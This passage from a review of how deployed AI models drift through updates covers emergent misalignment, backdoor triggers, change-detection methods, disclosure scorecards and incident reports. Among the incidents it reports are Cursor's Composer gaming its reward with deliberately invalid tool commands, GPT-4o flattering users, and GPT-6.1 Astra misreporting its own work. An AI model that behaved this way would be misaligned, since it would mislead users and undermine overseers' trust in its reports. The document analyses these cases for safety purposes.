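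Retraining worked better than mixing. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o entirely on flawed code and then on 10,000 good examples. With the code format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or about ten in 2,400. That is a large improvement, though the original model gave no misaligned answers.

They also tested inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models. During training, the developer adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as one saying that the model is malicious, and removes the instruction afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to misbehave only when told to. It worked on the usual questions, but some harmless instructions brought the misbehaviour back, including one to be an honest assistant. An instruction not to worry about offending politically correct people, much like the one that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic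 output, had an especially strong effect. Training the model on answers it had generated itself reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Removing bad examples before training may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted every sequence containing a number with an unpleasant association, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. They found that the misalignment could still pass to the second model. A developer who trains each version on the previous version's output therefore can't rely on a filter that removes only objectionable content.

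### Scale, real users and testing before release

The experiments on long series of updates used much smaller models than the leading commercial ones, and larger models may not be more robust. GPT-4.1 was more prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o, and Guo and colleagues cite evidence that larger models revert more strongly towards their early training. However, a large company can do much more safety training than a university laboratory. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether protections that work at one point will still work after a long and varied series of updates.

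Most of these experiments also trained a model to imitate fixed examples, whereas Cursor's Composer learns by reinforcement from people's reactions. In the experiments that Pu and colleagues review, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than imitation did, so the laboratory results may exaggerate how much a product like Composer would forget. The results are less informative about what Composer's users might teach it. Pu and colleagues also describe agents that became more likely to take unsafe actions when they had memories of carrying out harmless tasks. Memories of refusing made unsafe actions less likely, but also made the agents refuse more legitimate requests. How a deployed system drifts may therefore depend on the work its users give it, which no laboratory can fully reproduce.

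Finally, the researchers usually only measured the damage, whereas a careful developer would have rejected the update. A developer who ran the 330 requests after training on Alpaca would have seen the harmful answers and kept the old version. One study in Pu and colleagues' survey did screen its updates. It accepted a new version only if it was safer and still followed instructions and helped with legitimate requests well enough compared with the original model. The four models in that study went through only one to three accepted rounds each.

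A model can also learn to misbehave only in circumstances that a gate's tests leave out. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests that ended in three magic words, and on examples of refusing the same requests without those words. The trained model gave the most harmful kind of answer 4.2% of the time on the ordinary test, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% of the time when the magic words were added. An attacker planted that trigger, but the fish recipes and the code format show that a trigger can also form by accident. Testers can look for accidental triggers by adding cues from the latest training data to their questions, if the developer tells them what the data contained.

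## Measurements of systems in public use

Outsiders can ask a public system the same questions at different times, but they usually don't know what its developer changed in between. Operators know what they changed and can see how people responded, but they choose which results to publish.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the best-known early comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on eight tasks. GPT-4 did slightly better on visual puzzles in June than in March, and the table gives its other results.

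| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a number puzzle | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions with a known trick for evading safeguards | Answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion survey | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
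| Programming | Code passed as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programming, after removing extra text | Code passed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that the study showed a change in behaviour, which is different from a loss of capability. A model gains its abilities in the long first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is cheap and developers do it often, and it can bring out or suppress an ability.

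The programming results support this criticism. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. The first version of the study counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was otherwise correct. When Chen and colleagues later removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one.

The results on prime numbers are harder to interpret. The study's first version tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a large drop in accuracy.

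The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. AI as Normal Technology left out those with a factor below 30, but about 95% of composites in the range have one, and many are even. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easy cases when told to reason step by step. The June version did not follow that instruction, and the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to four in June. Without the instruction, the two versions' scores were much closer, at 59.6% and 51.0%.

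A change in behaviour can break a product even when the output improves. GPT-4's code had improved by June, but software that relied on getting plain code from it would have failed. Averages can also hide changes that matter to individual users. GPT-4's medical exam score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

Some differences between versions arise by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% differed between the March and June versions.

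OpenAI had published both snapshots under separate names, so the study measured the effect of a known release and can't show how often the company made silent updates. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that GPT-4 might do worse on some tasks, although most measures had improved.

### Detecting changes from outside

Repeating a whole benchmark every few hours is expensive. One project that ran standard tests on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because of the cost. Newer methods need only tiny requests, but they check only whether a model's output has changed, not whether it is better or worse.

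Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" through its API, the interface by which other software calls it. They ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the method averages several samples from each of two periods and calculates

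S = (1/n) × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. In the laboratory, the researchers tested whether S was too large to be chance by repeatedly shuffling the samples between the two periods. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

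They then monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They had also asked companies about earlier suspected changes. Two of the companies did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

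The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They observed these endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, at 95% confidence. They also set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed small changes.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. With randomness set to zero, a model usually gives the same reply every time, but in a near-tie, tiny variations in the computation can change which token it picks. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token.

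The test takes three samples for each of five such prompts. If an unchanged model picks evenly between two tokens, its three samples will agree a quarter of the time, and will agree on all five prompts only about once in a thousand tests. The researchers checked 53 inexpensive endpoints every day for 23 days, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found changes at eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, a rate that may not hold for more expensive services. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

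These rates include changes to hardware and software as well as to models. They also can't show whether anyone reviewed a change, because a carefully tested replacement and an accidental change would look the same. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could evade some tests by recognising their unusual requests and sending them to the original model.

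Monitoring an API may also miss what happens in a chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the API and the chatbot behaved very differently in long personal conversations, although OpenAI presented them as the same or nearly the same model. ChatGPT's behaviour through the API changed dramatically between mid-August and early October 2025.

Measuring a change in behaviour takes more care than detecting a difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a study in which misaligned answers rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, although two tests of an unchanged model might differ by that much. Kaplan therefore first compares a model with itself, then states the smallest shift the test can reliably detect. With a modest number of questions, the test could detect shifts of a few percentage points.

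Such a test can still miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. By default, the model reasoned step by step before answering. An outsider who tested only that setting would have reported no change, because even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice.

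### What companies disclose about changes

Outsiders would have less need to detect changes if companies reported them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) scores nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts that serve several companies' models on what the public can find out about changes after release.

The main scorecard's 29 questions cover version names, change logs, differences between chatbots and APIs, the retirement of old models, links between safety tests and the versions in use, and how easily outsiders can repeat and monitor results. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18, while xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 12 and Meta 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

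| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias currently uses | 2 of 9 |
| Changes relevant to safety marked in the change log | 2 of 9 |
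| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most companies publish substantial safety results, but customers can't confirm that those results describe the model they are using. For example, OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't identify the snapshot that produced its results.

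Anthropic came closest to measuring the system in public use, stating that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest results from several internal versions, and outsiders had to trust that the released snapshot was the one answering their requests.

Aliases make the problem worse because the model behind the name can change. DeepSeek documented ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, so a test of "deepseek-chat" could soon describe a model that customers no longer received. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

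Abraham and Bucknall gave the hosts a separate test of four questions. Six hosts scored three points and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts can cut costs by storing weights less precisely, but this may alter the model's answers. Replicate identifies each model version by a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator who records the code can later check that the version is still the same, so it is technically possible to keep a test result linked to the model that was tested.

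The scorecard reflects one person's judgement, based on public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so it is unclear how closely two raters would agree. The one-point difference between OpenAI and Cohere therefore means little. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about how many companies document changes in behaviour, giving both three and four.

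The scores measure disclosure, not the number of silent updates or the quality of internal review. Meta could have tested every change thoroughly and still scored 8 if it published little about the tests. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. They also propose triggers for disclosure and retesting.

### Systems that learn from live use

Some companies have openly described systems that update their weights much more often. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system of the same name from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Cursor has trained two coding models, Composer and Tab, on live use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. All the figures in this table come from the developers.

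| | Monolith (2022) | Tab (2025) | Composer (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update interval | About a minute for data on users and items, a day for the shared network | 1.5 to 2 hours | As little as five hours |
| Reported gain | 14–18% better ranking of adverts in a live test | 28% higher acceptance rate, with 21% fewer suggestions | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies |
| Check described before each update | None | None | Automatic evaluation suites |
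| Gaming of the reward described | None | None | Two cases |

Monolith stores a list of numbers for each user and item, such as a video or advert. A neural network combines these lists to predict what a user will click. Monolith retrains the lists as people use the service. About once a minute, it sends the changed lists to the live system, where they take effect immediately. It updates the network's shared weights only once a day because they change more slowly. Monolith also saves a daily copy to recover from server failures.

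ByteDance measured the benefit of frequent updates by how reliably the system ranked items that people clicked above items they didn't. In a simulation with a week of advertising data, a model that stopped learning after five days scored about 79.4%. Models updated every five hours, every hour and every half hour scored 79.66%, 79.78% and 79.80%. Most of the gain came from updating every five hours, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing. In the live advertising test, the gain was much larger, 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

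These gains may not apply to language models. Liu, Zou and colleagues explain that a recommender needs frequent updates because a user's interests can change within minutes, whereas patterns in language hardly change. A chatbot still needs recent news, but a search tool can provide much of it.

Tab's reward is simple enough to work through. In a simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe, the model receives 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when a user rejects one and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

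0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. This teaches it to stay silent when unsure, which can raise the acceptance rate without improving its suggestions. With 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions would have risen by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users had fewer distractions, but the usefulness of the suggestions increased less than the 28% figure implies.

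Cursor deploys new versions of Tab so often because its training method works best with users' reactions to the current version. Reactions to an older version are a less accurate guide, so Cursor deploys each version to collect data for the next. At two hours a step, it can make 12 adjustments a day, but a two-week human review of each version would reduce this to about two a month. Automatic tests suit this kind of training far better. A company could also train on the reactions of a small group of users and give everyone else reviewed snapshots, though it would collect less data.

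Composer learned to game its reward despite Cursor's evaluation suites. It learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, and to deliberately issue invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing those tasks. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid commands as bad results.

In their account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such gaming more common but also easier to notice. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users complain when their work isn't done. This helps only with faults that users notice and care about. Gaming also occurs outside live training. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor said that training Composer 2.5, a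 named release, on many more artificial tasks had made it more prone to gaming its rewards. The company used automated monitoring tools to find these problems.

Cursor was open about its training method, but when it released Composer 2, it did not mention that the model was based on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users discovered this, and Cursor said it should have disclosed it from the start.

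### Acceptance rates and safety

The published gains mostly describe what a company's customers liked. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, for example, reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters for the company's Copilot coding assistant. These figures help a company decide whether an update improves its product, but they are a poor guide to safety.

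Rare faults have little effect on an acceptance rate. Suppose an update doubles the share of suggestions with a serious security flaw, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The acceptance rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points if users rejected every additional flawed suggestion, and not at all if they didn't notice the flaws. But a service that showed 100 million suggestions a day would produce 100,000 more flawed ones daily.

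Users may also approve of something harmful. A person who asks for help with a scam will be more satisfied if the model complies, and the victim has no way to reject the answer. Flattery can please the person it harms. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users, and early testers seemed to like it, but OpenAI soon withdrew it.

Cursor could include tests for security flaws and harmful requests in the suites that each version of Composer must pass. Jackson and colleagues name only one such suite, Cursor's own CursorBench, and give no safety results for successive versions.

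## Case reports of updates that went wrong

Developers sometimes explain publicly how an update went wrong. Their accounts include details that outsiders can't observe, such as which tests they ran beforehand and why they released the update anyway.

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay, meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person. Microsoft did not mention any step at which its staff would approve what Tay learned.

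According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built a lot of filtering into its chatbot Tay, run user studies with varied groups and tested it under a range of conditions. It also had experience with a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, used by some 40 million people in China. But within 24 hours of Tay's release, a group of users made a coordinated attack on a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked, and Tay posted offensive words and images. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted users and later produced inflammatory posts of its own.

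Tay was offline two days after its launch. Microsoft didn't restore an earlier version and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users.

Microsoft didn't explain the weakness, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned and how much it was only repeating. Microsoft mainly needed better filters if Tay was repeating what people typed, but if it was learning, a delay between learning something and using it would have let staff look at the new material first. XiaoIce's good record was little help in either case, because a trial can only reveal the problems that its own users cause, and XiaoIce's users had not attacked it in this way.

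Microsoft concluded that it could not predict every kind of misuse without learning from mistakes in public. That is a fair reason to involve users early, but it isn't a reason to start with all of Twitter.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that passed the company's checks but that OpenAI withdrew within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI had meant to make the model more intuitive and helpful.

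OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated it. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

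An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.75. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn good ratings was likely to do well.

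No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this vague complaint against favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

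The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) notes that ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, one of whom reported that the chatbot had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

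A faster rollback could have ended the problem a day or two sooner, and a longer staged rollout would have reached fewer people before the complaints came in. But a specific test for sycophancy would have helped most, because it could have stopped the update before release. Waiting longer would have achieved little while OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy.

The rollback worked, but it could only restore GPT-4o's earlier level of sycophancy. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. People had also filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. These links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, and a version that was in use for five days can't account for them. OpenAI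 later retired GPT-4o and said that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic.

### What OpenAI changed, and two later decisions

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to have volunteers try some releases first. The company had not announced the April update in advance, and it said it would now explain even subtle updates and their known faults.

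In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive and worse at asking for authorisation. For example, it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. The cancellation looks like a real change, because in early 2025 OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress, not to block releases.

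The new policy may not have been the only reason. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the company was investigating a series of security incidents at the time and had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites.

A month later, OpenAI made the opposite choice about a smaller regression. On October 29 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the updated model made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six measures. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Its score on a mental health test fell by about three points, and the standard error of the new score was about one point.

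OpenAI published these results and released the update anyway. The update made more factual errors than the version just before it, but fewer than the model OpenAI had offered in August. Whether it would pass a test on factual errors therefore depends on which earlier version it is compared with, as in the simulations of diagnostic software by Feng and colleagues.

### A habit that spread between models

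OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that was much less serious but lasted much longer. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits and included the names of creatures in the check because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin". ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, since a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless.

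The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Researchers then compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the answers with creatures. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Pacchiardi and colleagues group the case with emergent misalignment.

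Training on the model's own output probably made the habit stronger. Developers often use answers from one stage of training as examples for a later stage. If the first stage rewards a playful answer that happens to mention a goblin, that answer can become an example that teaches the model to mention goblins more often. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

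OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even without a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product that discouraged mentioning them.

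Slower releases would not have helped much here. The fault persisted through several discrete releases, although OpenAI could have noticed it at each one, and the long training time delayed the repair. The company needed a way to compare each version's habits with those of much older versions, and to check which habits its rewards were reinforcing. Rollback was a poor remedy because returning to a model without the habit would have meant losing months of other improvements.

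Mentions of goblins are easy to count once someone thinks to look for them. A subtler habit, such as a slight tendency to recommend one company's products, could spread the same way and be much harder to notice.

### Grok's old instructions

The Grok incident of July 2025 began with a change to software outside the core model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update accidentally added outdated instructions to those Grok received on the social network X. They told Grok not to be afraid to offend, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. When a conversation contained hate speech, Grok therefore tended to reply in the same tone. It praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

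xAI has said that it normally tests both a new model and the complete chatbot before release, but it didn't explain how the old instructions got past those tests. It noticed the problem on the morning of July 8. Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025) reports that X removed posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the chatbot on X.

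The problem partly returned after xAI deleted Grok's old instructions, even though deleting text should be the easiest kind of rollback. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that when people asked Grok for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" joke. Deleting the instructions had not removed what people had written about Grok in the meantime, so xAI had to change the instructions again.

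The cause may also have been more complicated than xAI's explanation implies. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Maginative reports that on July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. If he was right, the old instructions brought out a tendency already in the weights.

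The most useful precaution would have been to test the full text that Grok received after the update, with some hateful posts among the examples. Because Grok replied in public, many people would have seen its first posts even if the update had been rolled back within an hour.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers and tools

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the software that runs the models.

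The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of requests to that model. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the problem much worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the earlier message.

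The second fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third appeared when engineers tried to improve how the software chooses each token. They removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the fault behind it, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault that could make the software skip the most probable token.

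Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. Its tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

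Rollback worked once Anthropic knew what to reverse. The company removed the fault with foreign characters on September 2, eight days after introducing it. The routing fault took longest to resolve. Anthropic had a fix ready on September 4, but it didn't reach the last cloud service until September 18, more than six weeks after the fault began.

A fixed snapshot of Sonnet 4 would not have protected customers, because a snapshot fixes the weights but not the servers that run the model. Better tests of the live service would have helped most, and Anthropic promised to run them continuously. Spacing out the changes might also have helped, because three faults with different symptoms together looked like one random decline.

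Seven months later, something similar happened to Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes, none of which touched the weights:

| Change | Purpose | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits and lower use of users' allowances | March 4 | April 7 |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster and cheaper restarts | March 26 | April 10 |
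| An instruction to keep messages short | Less wordy answers | April 16 | April 20 |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that many users disliked, but the second contained a mistake. The software should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour, but it went on deleting it at every turn. Claude kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automatic code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch this. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the fault from staff, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They later gave the same code and the related code to two Claude models for review, and only the newer model found the mistake.

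The third change had gone through several weeks of internal testing without any sign of trouble. Engineers then removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic promised to run broader tests for every change to the system prompt. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less capable, although more time had not helped to reveal this problem.

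### Comparing the cases

| Case | What changed | How the fault came to light | How long it lasted | Did reversing it work? | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Posts, under users' influence | Public posts | Two days at most | Microsoft withdrew the product | Review of what users taught it, or better filters |
| GPT-4o | Weights | User feedback and monitoring | About five days | Yes, but some sycophancy remained | A test for sycophancy |
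| Goblins | Weights of several models | User complaints and staff | Five months or more | Only in part | Comparison with much older versions |
| Grok | Instructions | Public posts and complaints | 16 hours | Only in part | A test of the full instructions |
| Claude, 2025 | Server software | User complaints | Eight days to six weeks | Yes | Tests of the live service |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Settings, stored reasoning and instructions | User complaints | Four days to five weeks | Yes | Broader tests |

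A slower update cycle is the best remedy in at most one of these cases, Tay, where users' influence took effect at once. In the others, the company had already tested the change or had procedures for doing so, and running the same tests for longer would probably have given the same result. Widening access more slowly, however, would have limited the harm from the GPT-4o update, which reached all users about a day after the first ordinary users got it.

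Rolling back an update usually took much less time than noticing the fault and finding its cause. Anthropic could have reversed the routing change on the first day if it had known the change was causing problems. Developers would therefore gain more from monitoring that connects complaints to recent changes than from faster rollback.

These cases suggest that review gates can be useful, even though GPT-4o's fault passed one. Expert testers had doubts about the model, and OpenAI could have acted on them. In the cancelled Astra release, a gate stopped a model with known faults.

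### What case reports leave out

Companies decide what to publish about a failed update and when. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said mainly that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), who had called this explanation "relatively thin", welcomed the fuller account that followed three days later, which was the first to mention the testers' doubts. xAI also changed its account, first thanking users for helping it to "update the model", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), and later blaming the surrounding code. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked the company for written answers about its testing before release.

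Published cases also overrepresent faults that users can see and dislike. People complained about goblins, Thai characters and praise for Hitler. If an update made a model slightly worse at spotting a dangerous drug combination, users might not complain, and the fault might therefore go unreported.

Updates that cause no trouble rarely get a report, so we can't tell from these cases how often updates fail. The GPT-4o case comes closest to giving a failure rate, because OpenAI said it had made five major updates to the model, apparently including the one it withdrew. Even if those five were a random sample, one failure in five would fit any true rate from about 0.5% to 72%, and they aren't random, because OpenAI gave the number only after one of the updates had failed.

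## The record of medical devices, vehicles and ordinary software

Makers of medical devices, cars and ordinary software also keep changing products that people rely on. Medical AI is the closest comparison because its regulators have had to decide which changes to an approved model need a new review. Cars and ordinary software have a longer record of frequent updates, including one that crashed millions of computers in one morning.

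### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that wants to change the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness usually has to apply again. This process suits a device whose design rarely changes, such as a hip implant, better than a model that its maker could retrain every month.

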